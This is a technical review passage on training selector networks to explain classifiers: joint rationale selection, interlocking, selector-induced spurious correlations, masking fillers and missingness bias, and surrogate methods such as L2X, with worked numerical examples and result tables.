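These are strong results for a system that learned only from star ratings, but the measure is lenient because any word in the right sentence counts, even "the" or a full stop. It also compares the selected words with human judgements about a sentence's topic rather than with what the predictor relied on.

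A second experiment tested the system on finding similar questions on the forum AskUbuntu. Using about 12% of the text, the system reached a mean average precision (a measure of how high the right matches rank) of 54.6, compared with 53.0 for the full question bodies and 60.0 for the titles. Dropping most of the text helped slightly, probably because the question bodies contain a lot of irrelevant detail.

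### INVASE's third network

*INVASE* applies the same idea to features in general and uses a third network as the baseline. In each round of training, the selector draws a mask. The predictor receives the kept values and the mask, while the baseline receives the full input. The selector then learns from the difference between the predictor's and the baseline's log-probabilities for the true label, minus the penalty for kept features. This is an *actor-critic* scheme, a reinforcement-learning design in which one network chooses actions and others evaluate them.

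The baseline corrects for how hard each input is. Say the predictor gives the right label a probability of 0.90 on an easy masked input and 0.52 on a hard one. The logarithms are −0.105 and −0.654, so the second mask looks much worse. If the baseline gives 0.95 and 0.55 on the full inputs, subtracting the logarithms of those probabilities leaves −0.054 and −0.056. Both masks lost about the same small amount of information, and the selector gets nearly the same feedback for each.

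The subtraction introduces no bias because the subtracted amount is the same for every mask and the gradient of log s(z | x), averaged over all masks, is zero. The average is zero because the masks' probabilities always sum to one.

Giving the predictor the mask lets it distinguish a measured zero from a missing value. It also gives the predictor the selector's choices directly, which makes leakage through the mask easier.

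### Are these explanations faithful by construction?

Researchers often prefer this regime because they consider its explanations faithful automatically. Treviso and Martins report this view from earlier work, and *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* (2025) still describes the design as ensuring that the selected words "were responsible for the classification". The argument has four premises:

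1. The predictor receives the kept words and a fixed filler in place of the others.
2. A trained network's output depends only on its input.
3. So, for a given mask, changing a dropped word cannot change the output.
4. The predictor is the model in use, and not an imitation of some other model.

The conclusion is that the kept words account for the prediction. In *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization* (2021), Yu, Zhang and colleagues call the third step "certification of exclusion" and consider it a unique advantage over attention weights, because a word with a low attention weight can still strongly affect the output.

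The weak point is the phrase "for a given mask". In use, the selector computes the mask from the whole review, so a dropped word can still affect the prediction by changing the mask. Suppose a selector works out the verdict by itself, then keeps only the word "beer" if the review is positive and only "the" if it is negative. The predictor can get every review right by telling the two words apart. All four premises hold, but the explanation "beer" is useless because it doesn't show how the selector reached the verdict.

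Yu and colleagues acknowledge this objection, which they credit to other researchers. They reply that their method makes the selector more interpretable because it also trains the selector through an attention mechanism, and they see potential for fully interpretable systems. This reply is weak because the attention weights still come from an opaque recurrent network.

A better defence is the narrower claim by Baumhauer, Slijepcevic and Zeppelzauer (2021), in *Bounded logit attention*, that built-in explanations give true insight into some aspects of a model. On this reading, the guarantee covers only the step from the selected features to the output. Even this guarantee needs careful interpretation in their own system, which selects feature vectors from a map that a convolutional network has already computed. Unselected vectors can't affect the output, but each selected vector can draw on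 a wider region of the image than the square that represents it on the map, so a pixel outside the highlighted area may still have contributed.

### How joint training gets stuck

Joint training can also settle on poor features, even when better ones are available. Yu and colleagues call this *interlocking*. The predictor trains only on what the selector keeps. If the selector starts with poor features, the predictor learns to use those and stays bad at using others. Switching to better features would then increase the loss, so the selector doesn't switch.

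The two-feature example shows how large the barrier can be. In this example, x1 always equals the label and x2 is a copy that is wrong one time in ten. Suppose the selector starts by always keeping x2. The predictor learns to use x2 and reaches a loss of 0.325. It has not been trained on x1, so when it receives x1 it may give each class a probability of 0.5, for a loss of 0.693. The selector therefore keeps choosing x2. Switching to x1 lowers the loss only once the predictor gives the right class a probability above about 0.72 from x1, but the predictor isn't trained on x1 while the selector keeps x2.

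Yu and colleagues describe the same situation as a game with two sentences, the first more informative than the second. If the selector keeps the first sentence and the predictor specialises in it, each receives −1. If they both settle on the second, each receives −2. Switching back alone would then give the selector −10 or the predictor −20, so neither has a reason to switch.

They also prove that the training objective is concave in the probability of keeping each sentence when each selector is paired with its best predictor. For a fixed predictor, the average loss is linear in this probability, and choosing the best predictor for each selector means taking the lowest of many such lines at each point. The minima of a concave curve lie at its ends, so "always keep the worse sentence" can be a local minimum, but it isn't always one. In the two-feature example, a predictor flexible enough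 to handle both features has a best loss of 0.325 × (1 − π), where π is the probability of keeping x1. This loss falls steadily as π rises to 1, so always keeping the other feature is not a local minimum. Training can still get stuck on that feature because the predictor takes time to adapt.

To provoke interlocking, Yu and colleagues trained the predictor on only the first sentence of each beer review before joint training began. First sentences are usually about appearance, so they rarely help predict smell or palate. The table compares standard rationale selection with A2R, their proposed remedy. F1 combines the share of kept words that annotators also marked with the share of marked words that the selector kept.

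| Aspect and epochs of pre-training | Standard: accuracy | Standard: F1 | A2R: accuracy | A2R: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smell, 10 | 82.6 | 61.5 | 84.5 | 69.2 |
| Smell, 20 | 76.8 | 11.0 | 80.0 | 46.3 |
| Palate, 10 | 77.3 | 5.5 | 82.8 | 45.5 |
| Palate, 20 | 75.6 | 0.6 | 76.7 | 0.6 |

After 20 epochs of training on palate ratings, the standard selector kept the first sentence of every test review. The system still predicted 75.6% of the ratings correctly, so someone who looked only at accuracy could easily miss the failure.

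A2R adds a second predictor, which receives the whole review with each part weighted by the selector's attention. It therefore gets some training on every sentence with a non-zero weight. The selector learns from this second predictor, and a further loss term penalises disagreement between the two predictors. After training, only the predictor with hard masks is used, so the exclusion guarantee still holds. A2R failed in the hardest palate setting. A version with attention alone failed there too, so the researchers suspect that the predictor's gradients had become too small to learn from.

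The problem also occurs, in a milder form, in ordinary training without deliberate pre-training. In that setting, A2R raised F1 from 65.9 to 70.0 on smell and from 51.0 to 58.0 on palate, but only from 72.8 to 72.9 on appearance. In the first six epochs of training on palate, the standard selector picked passages about smell in more than 20% of the reviews.

*Interlock-Free Multi-Aspect Rationalization for Text Classification* (2022) points out that A2R cannot guarantee an escape from interlocking and needs an extra parameter tuned. Ruggeri and Signorelli (2024), in *Interlocking-free Selective Rationalization Through Genetic-based Learning*, make similar criticisms of earlier remedies in general. Their system, GenSPP, trains the two networks separately and uses a genetic search, which tries many candidate solutions instead of following one gradient. It outperformed several competitors on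 one synthetic and one real benchmark. Hide&Seek (2026), however, still learns selection and prediction together under a single objective.

### Correlations that the selector creates

Interlocking can involve features that predict the label, but less well than others. *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (Liu, Niu and colleagues, 2025) describes a worse case, where the selector makes a meaningless feature predictive.

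Suppose half of all reviews are positive and every review contains both a full stop and a comma, so the presence of either mark doesn't indicate whether a review is positive. Early in training, the selector happens to keep the full stop in 60% of positive reviews and 40% of negative ones, and the comma in the rest. Now 60% of the reviews reduced to a full stop are positive, so the predictor learns to associate full stops with positive reviews. The selector can then lower its loss by keeping the full stop in even more of the positive reviews, which it can identify because it has access to the whole text. Liu and colleagues show a similar case, which they acknowledge is cherry-picked, where the selector kept only a full stop from a positive review of a beer's appearance.

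In the data, the label Y is independent of the punctuation mark T, so P(Y | T) = P(Y). Once a particular selector g has chosen what to show, the two are dependent, so P(Y | T, g) ≠ P(Y). Cleaning the dataset doesn't remove this correlation, because the dataset never contained it. This undermines the main attraction of the free in-situ regime, which is that its explanations describe the data. The full stop accurately shows what the predictor used, but gives the reader no information about beer.

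In the experiment that prompted this work, Liu and colleagues trained a selector to keep about 10% of each text, with no incentive to help prediction. A predictor trained on these fragments reached about 95% accuracy on the training reviews. A predictor trained on full texts got only about 58% from the same fragments, so the researchers conclude that the fragments contain little real sentiment. But the second predictor had not been trained on fragments, which could also explain part of its low score. The first predictor did not generalise well to validation reviews, so it had probably memorised much of its training set. The experiment shows that a predictor can fit meaningless selections, but it does not show that the selector created a stable code.

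In a more direct experiment, they trained an "attacker", a second selector that looks for words in a review that make the predictor give the wrong answer. For example, if the predictor treats full stops as positive, the attacker can keep the full stop in a negative review. The attacker succeeded very often against standard rationale selection. To counter this, they also trained the predictor to give every class equal probability when it receives the attacker's selection. This reduced the attacker's success rate to around 50%, which is close to chance.

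An attacker could also pick genuine praise from a mixed but negative review, and the predictor would then learn to ignore praise. Liu and colleagues argue that the damage is limited as long as praise is at least as common in positive reviews as in negative ones. In the worst case, praise is equally common in both. Half of the training examples with praise then have a target probability of 1 and half have a target of 0.5, so the predictor learns to output 0.75, which is still positive.

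The remedy improved F1 over the standard method in all nine comparisons on beer reviews, by 0.9 to 9 points. On hotel reviews about service, F1 rose from 33.5 to 47.1 while accuracy fell from 97.5% to 97.0%, so accuracy again did not reflect the quality of the explanations. The text experiments used a single random seed, so the smaller gains may be noise, though F1 rose every time.

### The cost in accuracy, and the case for interpretable models

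A predictor that receives only part of the input may make more errors. Treviso and Martins trained two rationalizers and an ordinary recurrent classifier with attention on the same four text datasets. One rationalizer was Lei and colleagues' method. The other came from *Interpretable Neural Predictions with Differentiable Binary Variables* (Bastings, Aziz and Titov, 2019), which replaced the zero-or-one draws with a continuous variable that can still be exactly zero. That paper's stated goal was to match full-text systems while using only part of the text. The table gives accuracy in percent.

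| Model | SST | IMDB | AgNews | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier, full text | 86.16 | 91.79 | 96.28 | 75.80 |
| Lei and colleagues' method | 81.99 | 86.99 | 95.68 | 70.12 |
| Bastings and colleagues' method | 84.13 | 91.06 | 96.38 | 74.36 |
| Linear model on word counts | 82.54 | 88.96 | 95.62 | 68.78 |

Lei and colleagues' method loses four to six points on three of the datasets, and it does worse than the simple linear model on two sentiment datasets, SST and IMDB. The newer method loses about two points at most and gains slightly on the AgNews news articles. Both methods discard words, so the older method probably loses much of its accuracy because it is hard to train, although the two may also have kept different amounts of text.

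On images, training a selector with the classifier can leave accuracy almost unchanged. Baumhauer and colleagues trained a network to distinguish handwritten threes from eights and got a mean accuracy of 99.3% with their selection module and 99.4% without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. Senetaire and colleagues found that their jointly trained models were about as accurate as ordinary classifiers, which reached 97% on the paired digit and clothing images and 92% at recognising smiles in photographs of celebrities. In these tasks, a small part of the image is enough to determine the answer. Accuracy could fall more in tasks where the evidence is spread over the whole input.

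Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that people should stop explaining black boxes in high-stakes decisions and always use interpretable models instead. One reason to agree is that a post-hoc explanation can misdescribe the model, so users always have to ask how faithful it is, as Baumhauer and colleagues note. Senetaire and colleagues answer that, in practice, people use black boxes because they predict better. That argument is fairly weak for the tasks above, because the better joint methods lose two points or less.

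Rudin's call for interpretable models only partly supports joint training, because the selector and the predictor are both neural networks that nobody can read. A hospital that replaced a black box with such a pair would know which laboratory values reached the predictor, but not why the selector chose them or how the predictor combined them into a diagnosis.

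## Training a selector against a classifier that stays fixed

Someone who has to explain a classifier already in use can leave its weights alone and train only the selector. In self post-hoc training, where the classifier's own output is the target, each step goes as follows:

1. Run the classifier f on the full input and record its probability for each class.
2. Run the selector on the same input and draw a mask.
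3. Fill in the removed features.
4. Run f again on the filled-in input.
5. Compute the loss. It is the negative log-probability of each class in the second output, weighted by that class's probability in the first, plus the penalty for kept features.
6. Adjust the selector's weights to lower the loss, and leave f unchanged.

Fixed-predictor in-situ training skips the first step and compares the second output with the label. In both regimes, the selector works without f after training.

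Even when f is frozen, training a selector with a relaxed mask requires the derivatives of f's output with respect to its input, because the gradient has to pass backwards through f to reach the selector. The score-function estimator is noisier but needs only f's outputs, so it can be used when f is a black box.

### A masking network for images

Dabkowski and Gal (2017), in *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers*, trained an early selector against a fixed classifier. Searching for a mask separately for each image usually took more than 100 iterations, whereas their network produces a mask in one pass and handles over 100 images per second.

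The network receives an image x and a class c, and outputs a mask m with values between 0 and 1. Training minimises

λ₁ TV(m) + λ₂ AV(m) − log f_c(x with only m kept) + λ₃ f_c(x with m removed)^λ₄

where f_c is the classifier's probability for class c. TV adds up the squared differences between neighbouring mask values, which favours smooth masks, and AV is the average mask value, which favours small ones. The third term is low when the classifier still recognises the class from the kept region. The fourth is low when it no longer recognises the class from the rest of the image.

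The last two terms can favour very different regions. In a picture of several seals, part of one seal's face was enough for the classifier to be over 90% confident, but removing all the evidence took a much larger region. Dabkowski and Gal set λ₃ to 5 and λ₄ to 0.3. The small exponent heavily penalises even faint remaining evidence. Cutting the class's probability from 0.01 to 0.001 lowers the loss by about 0.63, compared with 0.045 for an exponent of 1. The masks therefore tend to cover everything that suggests the class, not just the few features that suffice.

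The paper gives weights of 10 for smoothness and 0.001 for area. With these weights, shrinking the mask from the whole image to a tenth of it would reduce the area penalty by only 0.0009, so the two weights may be listed in the wrong order.

Dabkowski and Gal also warn that removing evidence can introduce new evidence. For example, a green patch may suggest grass and so raise the probability of "giraffe". Even a mask with barely visible irregularities can make a classifier stop recognising a tabby cat. To make these effects harder to exploit, they fill the removed region with a strongly blurred copy of the image half the time, and otherwise with a random colour plus noise. Covert and colleagues object that blurring doesn't fully remove a feature because the blurred image still depends on it.

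During training, the class c is the true label 70% of the time. The rest of the time it is a false class and only the area penalty applies, which keeps the network from ignoring c and always masking the dominant object. Because its target is the true label, the method counts as fixed-predictor in-situ, although its purpose is to explain the classifier. If the classifier mistakes a husky for a polar bear, training still rewards a mask that makes "husky" more likely. Using the classifier's predicted class as c would bring the method much closer to self post-hoc training.

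Dabkowski and Gal trained one masking network for each of three ImageNet classifiers, on 250,000 images. They drew the tightest box around each mask and counted an error if the box overlapped too little with the annotated object. The error rate was 36.7% for ResNet-50, 36.9% for GoogLeNet and 39.8% for AlexNet. For GoogLeNet, searching for each mask separately gave 43.1%, and a fixed box in the centre of the image gave 46.3%.

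Masks score well on this test if they cover the object, whether or not the classifier used it. The masking network also contains a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, so it could find the object without learning much about the classifier it is meant to explain. Dabkowski and Gal trained another network from scratch on the small CIFAR-10 images and still got clear masks, but they concede that the masking network may have its own biases. *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) feeds the classifier's internal activations to the masking network. This ties the mask more closely to the classifier but requires access to the classifier's internals.

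### Selecting features whose removal changes the output

The usual objective looks for features that are sufficient to recover the output. Panda and colleagues look for features whose removal disturbs it most. For each image, they select k patches S to maximise the conditional mutual information

I(X_S; Y | X_rest) = H(Y | X_rest) − H(Y | X)

where H is the entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and Y is the classifier's output. The second term doesn't depend on the selection, so the task is to make the output as uncertain as possible given the remaining patches. Panda and colleagues call this quantity causal strength. To derive it, they assume that pixels depend only on other pixels in the same patch, which is clearly false for a pen stroke that crosses several patches.

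The training loop is the self post-hoc one, with the mask reversed. The classifier runs on the full image and on a copy with the selected patches set to zero, and the selector learns to minimise

E[ Σ f(y | x) log f(y | x with S set to zero) ]

summed over the classes y. Panda and colleagues say that the method uses only the classifier's output probabilities. This is true of the loss, but they train with Gumbel-softmax masks, so they need gradients through the classifier too.

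This objective has the advantage of giving no credit to features the classifier never uses, since removing them cannot change its output. By contrast, the usual self post-hoc objective with conditional imputation can select an unused feature that predicts the output well. The disadvantage is that if the classifier uses two identical features, neither gets credit, because the conditional mutual information of each is zero when the other supplies the same information.

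The training loss also differs from the entropy it stands in for. With two classes, entropy peaks at about 0.69, when the classifier gives both the same probability, but the loss has no upper limit. If the classifier gave the correct class a probability of 1 on the full image, removing patches scores 0.69 when it makes the classes equally likely and 4.61 when it raises the wrong class to 99%. Training therefore favours patches whose removal makes the classifier assign a high probability to the wrong class. On images of threes and eights, blacking out the left-hand strokes of an eight leaves something like a three. These patches do distinguish the two digits, but the classifier's input is now a picture of a different digit rather than an eight with missing parts.

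*Causally-Informed Instance-Wise Feature Selection for Explaining Visual Classifiers* (Tan, 2025) also selects patches for each image and has the same objective, but estimates it differently. It measures how similar the images in a training batch are in their selected patches, remaining patches and outputs, then computes entropies from the eigenvalues of the resulting similarity matrices, without an extra network. The amount of computation grows with the cube of the batch size. The formula uses the classifier's outputs only for full images, but the paper's diagram also shows the classifier running on masked ones.

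Both papers repeat the L2X check, in which the original classifier receives only the selected features, with zeros elsewhere. The table shows the percentage of images for which the classifier's prediction from this input matches its prediction from the full image. Each digit or clothing image has 49 patches.

| Task and amount kept | Panda and colleagues | L2X, their runs | Tan | INVASE, Tan's runs | L2X, Tan's runs |
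|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three or eight, 4 patches | 95.3 | 94.2 | 95.1 | 94.5 | 94.0 |
| T-shirt or boot, 4 patches | 91.0 | 88.5 | 91.4 | 90.2 | 88.7 |
| Bird or truck, 20% of pixels | 60.0 | 51.0 | 60.8 | 58.2 | 51.3 |
| Bird or truck, 40% of pixels | 78.0 | 66.0 | 78.5 | 75.2 | 66.1 |

Tan's method came first on all 14 pairs of classes in the paper, but the comparison did not include Panda and colleagues' method. On the pairs that both papers used, the two methods' results differ by less than the variation between runs, so there is no sign that the new estimator selects better patches.

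The comparison with L2X is not quite fair either. L2X trains its selector with a new predictor that learns to handle zeros, but the test uses the original classifier, which was not trained on them. On birds and trucks, even the better methods are not far above the 50% expected from guessing when they keep 20% of the pixels. This may be because they select the wrong pixels or because the classifier doesn't work well on images that are mostly zeros, and the test doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

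### How hiding features can correct a classifier

As in the two-feature example, a selector trained on labels can correct a fixed classifier by hiding a misleading feature. Dabkowski and Gal describe a classifier that recognises polar bears by the snow, because no other class in its training data contains any. Suppose such a classifier distinguishes polar bears from huskies by adding up log-odds. Snow adds 3 to the score for "polar bear", pointed ears subtract 2, and a hidden feature counts as 0. A husky in the snow scores 1, so the classifier gives "polar bear" a probability of 0.73. The selector must keep one of the two features.

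| Feature kept | Probability of "polar bear" | Loss against the label | Loss against the classifier's own output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both, for comparison | 0.73 | 1.31 | 0.58 |
| Snow | 0.95 | 3.05 | 0.86 |
| Ears | 0.12 | 0.13 | 1.59 |

A selector trained with self post-hoc training keeps the snow that caused the classifier's mistake. If the selector is instead trained in-situ with a fixed predictor, it keeps the ears, and the same classifier gets the answer right.

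No label is available once the system is in use, so the selector has to determine from the photo alone when the snow is misleading. To hide the snow in husky photos but keep it in polar bear photos, the selector must tell the two animals apart to some extent. A large selector could do most of the recognition itself, with the fixed classifier only converting its choices into a class.

Training fits LEX's average prediction over masks to the labels. The classifier's prediction from the full input enters that average only through the mask that keeps every feature, so Senetaire and colleagues attribute the explanation to the combined system.

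Senetaire and colleagues suggest this regime when the black box can be changed, because the regime can then "improve and explain" the predictions. The classifier's weights stay the same, so in practice the change is to put the selector in front of it. If an organisation keeps using the classifier alone, its predictions don't improve and the selector doesn't explain them.

### One weight per feature for the whole dataset

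*Post-Hoc Feature Selection Layer for Neural Networks Interpretability* (Suwa, Silveira e Silva and Grisci, 2026) uses a much simpler design. It puts a layer with one trainable weight per feature in front of a frozen network for tabular data. The layer multiplies each feature by its weight, treating negative weights as zero, and a penalty pushes all weights towards zero. The weights are the same for every input, so selection is static, and a feature that matters only for some inputs gets a single compromise weight.

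The paper is unclear about whether the weights are trained to match the model's own outputs or the labels. It describes the weights as tuned to the model's "learned outputs", but it reports a standard classification loss and treats better accuracy as a benefit, which suggests labels. All weights start at 1, so the network's output is unchanged at first. If that output were the target, the prediction loss would start at its minimum and only the penalty would move the weights away from 1.

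With the layer in place, accuracy rose from 94.5% to 97.0% on breast cancer data with six classes and from 80.0% to 82.7% on liver cancer data, but fell from 97.6% to 97.3% on spam emails. The breast cancer dataset has 151 samples, with about 15 used for testing, so the gain there is less than half an extra correct prediction per test. If that gain is real and the layer's training target was the labels, it is the same effect as in the husky example, and the weights describe the network together with the layer.

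The synthetic tests show more clearly how well the layer finds relevant features. With 2 informative features out of 50, it found both every time. With 30 out of 100, its top 30 included 90.6% of the informative ones, compared with 96–99% for established post-hoc methods and 100% for a similar layer trained together with its network. When Suwa and colleagues set each method's top features to zero, the network's performance dropped by similar amounts for all methods. They acknowledge that the layer does poorly with more than two classes and is unsuitable for images, where the same pixel can mean different things in different pictures.

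### When a zero is evidence

All these methods run the classifier on inputs unlike its training data, and an ordinary classifier treats the filler as a measurement.

Suppose a classifier predicts diabetes from blood sugar alone, with log-odds of −7.5 plus 0.05 for every milligram per decilitre. It gives a probability of 0.08 at a reading of 100 and 0.92 at a reading of 200. One patient in five has a reading of 200 and the others have 100. Each record also includes whether the patient takes insulin, which the classifier ignores, and 90% of patients on insulin have a reading of 200. An explainer keeps only the insulin entry for a patient with a reading of 200.

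| Filler for blood sugar | Classifier's output | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0006 | What is the output for this patient with a blood sugar of 0? |
| Marginal | 0.25 | What is the average output if the reading comes from a random patient? |
| Conditional | 0.84 | What output is likely if only the insulin entry is known? |

The zero makes the classifier almost certain that the patient is healthy, although no living patient has such a reading. A selector trained on labels could exploit this by hiding the blood sugar of every healthy patient.

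Image classifiers have the same problem. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out square patches of ImageNet photos and gave them to a ResNet-50. As they blacked out more patches, its predictions shifted towards a few unrelated classes such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton", which look rather like a photo with black squares. Once a quarter of the image was black, most predictions had little to do with its content. Removing the least relevant patches first also changed the predictions quickly, so the loss of useful information can't explain most of the effect.

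This affected the explanations as well. Jain and colleagues ran LIME on the same classifier with eight different filler colours, and the explanations agreed with each other hardly more than random ones did. Removing the highest-ranked patches changed the ResNet's predictions about as fast with random rankings as with rankings from its own LIME explanations. A selector trained against such a classifier faces the same distortion and could even learn to find masks that exploit it.

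Vision transformers can avoid this problem because they process an image as a set of patches. Jain and colleagues left the removed patches out of the set. The transformer usually kept its original prediction even when large parts of the image were missing, and when the prediction changed, the new class was usually related to the original one. This method needs no filler or retraining, which makes it attractive for self post-hoc training when the classifier is a transformer.

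### The case for marginal and for conditional draws

For other classifiers, random draws can replace the zeros. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019) makes a causal argument for marginal draws, in which explaining a model means finding how its output changes when someone sets an input to a certain value. Setting the insulin entry by hand leaves the blood sugar unchanged, so the hidden blood sugar reading should be drawn from its distribution over all patients, not from patients on insulin. On this view, replacing the marginal draws in SHAP with better approximations of conditional ones is a mistake. In the example, the marginal output of 0.25 is the average over all patients, which correctly shows that the insulin entry has no effect on the classifier. Chen, Janizek and colleagues also consider faithfulness to the model the right aim for most applications of explainable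 AI.

The main argument for conditional draws is still that marginal draws can produce impossible inputs. This is harmless in the diabetes example because the classifier uses only one feature. But in an image, marginal draws would surround the kept patches with pieces of unrelated photos. Conditional draws avoid this, but they can make features that the classifier never uses, such as the insulin entry, look important.

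In *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, Agarwal and Nguyen (2019) approximated conditional draws with an inpainter, a network that fills gaps in images with plausible content. They added it to three existing explanation methods and tested them on two photo datasets. The images looked more realistic, and the explanations scored better on three measures and depended less on the methods' settings. But an inpainter can restore the removed evidence. If a dog's head is missing from a photo, the inpainter may draw another one, and the classifier will still output "dog".

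### What the shape of a mask can reveal

The pattern of removed features can itself identify the class. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, took masks from eight standard explanation methods on CIFAR-10 and trained a ResNet-18 on the masks alone. It predicted the class with almost 80% accuracy for the most revealing method, compared with 85% for full images. This is possible because a mask can follow the outline of the object, such as a horse.

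Rong and colleagues studied tests that retrain a classifier on masked images, where the new classifier can learn what the mask shapes mean. A fixed classifier cannot adapt to the selector in this way. Its earlier training can still make it respond to mask shapes, as the crossword predictions show, and the selector can learn to use these responses. Freezing the classifier therefore prevents joint training from turning mask shapes into a code between the two networks, but does not guarantee that only the kept values affect the output.

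Rong and colleagues propose a filler that makes the mask harder to detect. It replaces each missing pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, counting direct neighbours twice as much as diagonal ones, and adds a little noise. The filler also made it more reliable to evaluate explanations with a fixed classifier. When the most important pixels were removed first, the rankings of the eight methods with a fixed and with a retrained classifier had a correlation of 0.15 using a constant filler and 0.84 using the new one. The constant filler therefore probably caused much of the disagreement between the two rankings.

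### Fine-tuning the classifier to accept masked inputs

Another remedy is to train the classifier on masked inputs before explaining it. When Jain and colleagues retrained the ResNet with half of the patches removed at random, it became much less likely to change its prediction as more patches were removed. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) reports a similar benefit with every filler tested and recommends this training to anyone who plans to produce such explanations.

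If the developer does this before the classifier goes into use, the explanation applies to the classifier that people use. For an existing classifier, *Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers* (2022) proposes fine-tuning a copy, which it calls a surrogate, on randomly masked images so that the copy's output on a masked image stays close to the original's output on the full image.

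The name fits because the copy also learns the correlations in the data. In the diabetes example, it would learn to output 0.84 from the insulin entry alone, even though the original never uses that entry. The two models could still agree perfectly on complete records. A selector trained against the copy might then choose the insulin entry, which would correctly explain the copy but not the original.

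Agreement on full inputs is not enough to show that an explanation of a fine-tuned classifier also applies to the original. *F-Fidelity* (2024) reports that fine-tuning barely changed accuracy on unmasked data. With half of the input perturbed, heavily fine-tuned models stayed above 60% accuracy, whereas the original fell below 40% with only a tenth perturbed. But heavier masking during fine-tuning also reduced agreement with the original's predictions. Some of this disagreement is intended, because fine-tuning is supposed to correct how the original responds to masked inputs.

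Khanal, Brodie and colleagues (2022) changed the classifier more thoroughly in *Causality for Inherently Explainable Transformers*, training a vision transformer to classify images and select patches at the same time. They used Panda and colleagues' loss for the selection. On images of threes and eights, with about 5% of the patches kept, the transformer's prediction matched its prediction from the full image in 93.6% of cases, compared with 74.4% for a separate selector trained against a frozen transformer. On images of clothing, with 10% kept, the two were almost equal, at 99.1% and 99.2%.

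However, each figure measures a classifier's agreement with itself, and the joint loss also trains the transformer to fail when the selected patches are missing. The higher agreement on digits may therefore come from a classifier that has learned to depend on a few patches, so it doesn't show that the explanation of the original classifier improved. Joint training also lowered accuracy on full images, from 99.3% to 96.8% on the digits and from 89.5% to between 82.5% and 84.7% on birds and trucks.

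## Training a second predictor to mimic a black-box model

Explaining a fixed classifier directly means running it on inputs with filled-in features, which it may handle badly. Surrogate post-hoc training instead runs the black box f only on complete, real inputs, once for each, and records the class probabilities. A selector and a new predictor then learn from these records. They need no gradients from f, so an auditor who can only send inputs to a company's model and read its outputs could train such an explainer. The drawback is that the explanations describe the new predictor, which only imitates f.

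### Three meanings of "surrogate"

For each input, LIME fits a small linear model, the surrogate, whose coefficients are the explanation. It fits this model to random variants of the input, which may be unlike any real case. *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (Burger, 2026) reports that adding normally distributed noise to five numerical features of census records made about 73% of the resulting records physically impossible, for example because a capital gain was negative. The share was no lower when the noise had the same correlations as the data.

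Senetaire and colleagues also use "surrogate" for REAL-X's predictor when it learns from data labels under random masks, with no black box involved. Covert and colleagues call this approach "missingness during training" and reserve "surrogate" for a predictor that learns to reproduce f's outputs from partly masked inputs, which is the meaning that applies here.

A predictor trained on labels and a surrogate trained to mimic f need separate names because they learn different things. In the two-feature example, the label equals x1, and f uses only x2, a faulty copy of x1. Given x1 alone, the predictor trained on labels assigns a probability of 1 to the class equal to x1, while the surrogate assigns it 0.82.

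### From mutual information to L2X's objective

Chen and colleagues start from the mutual information between the selected features X_S and a response Y, which measures how much knowing X_S reduces uncertainty about Y. The response is a class drawn from the model's probabilities P_m(y | x), so it represents the model's prediction rather than the true label. The derivation has four steps.

**Rewriting the mutual information.** By definition,

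I(X_S; Y) = E[ log P(X_S, Y) / (P(X_S) P(Y)) ] = E[ log P_m(Y | X_S) ] + H(Y)

The entropy H(Y) does not depend on the selector, so only the first term matters.

**Replacing the unknown conditional.** Computing P_m(Y | X_S) would require the model's average output over all inputs that share the kept values. L2X puts a learned distribution Q in its place. For any Q,

E[ log P_m(Y | X_S) ] ≥ E[ log Q(Y | X_S) ]

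because the difference between the two sides is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is never negative. Maximising the right-hand side over both Q and the selector therefore maximises a lower bound on the mutual information, up to the constant H(Y). The bound is exact only when Q equals P_m(Y | X_S).

In principle, every set of kept features needs its own Q. There are about 2.6 × 10¹⁹ ways to choose ten words from 400, so L2X uses a single network g for all of them. The input to g is always full-size, with zeros in place of the features that were not kept.

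**Relaxing the sampling.** L2X draws k relaxed vectors, each of which picks out roughly one feature. Entry i of such a vector is

C_i = exp((log p_i + G_i)/τ) / Σ_j exp((log p_j + G_j)/τ)

where p_i is the selector's probability for feature i, τ is the temperature, which Chen and colleagues set to 0.1, and G_i = −log(−log u_i) is noise computed from a uniform random number u_i. The relaxed mask V takes the largest of the k values at each position.

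The final objective is to maximise

E[ Σ_y P_m(y | x) log g(y | V ⊙ x) ]

where ⊙ multiplies the mask and the input entry by entry. After training, the sampling stops and the selector simply keeps the k features with the largest weights.

The paper also proves that, if the conditional were known exactly, an unrestricted selector would choose for each input the set that minimises the expected value of −log P_m(Y | x_S). This is the expected length of a message that conveys the model's response using a code based only on the selected features. In the two-feature example, the uncertainty about Y is ln 2 ≈ 0.693 when no feature is known. Knowing x2 lowers it to 0.325, and knowing x1 lowers it to 0.471. The mutual information with Y is therefore 0.368 for x2 and 0.222 for x1, so the ideal selector keeps x2.

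### L2X's results and post-hoc accuracy

On the film reviews, Chen and colleagues measured *post-hoc accuracy*, which is how often the original model's prediction stays the same when it receives only the selected features, with all others set to zero. The table gives the 2018 results in percent, next to the crowd workers' agreement with the model.

| Model explained | Features kept | Post-hoc accuracy | Agreement of human readers with the model |
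|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network, film reviews | 10 words | 90.8 | 84.4 |
| Recurrent network, film reviews | 1 sentence | 84.9 | 77.4 |
| Convolutional network, threes and eights | 4 of 49 patches | 95.8 | Not measured |

The paper's text gives 84.4% instead of 84.9% for the single sentence. Some selected words left readers neutral, and the paper doesn't make clear whether those reviews count as errors or are excluded from the total. If they are excluded, the human figures cover only the easier reviews.

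Post-hoc accuracy is computed with the original model rather than g, the network that L2X trains on inputs full of zeros, so the score also depends on how the original model handles such inputs. Padding was common in the film-review classifier's training data, since the average review fills only 231 of the 400 places, but inputs with ten scattered words among 390 blanks were uncommon. In the digit images, zero is the black of the background, so an empty patch looks like a place without ink, which is evidence about the digit. The zeros can therefore raise the score as well as lower it.

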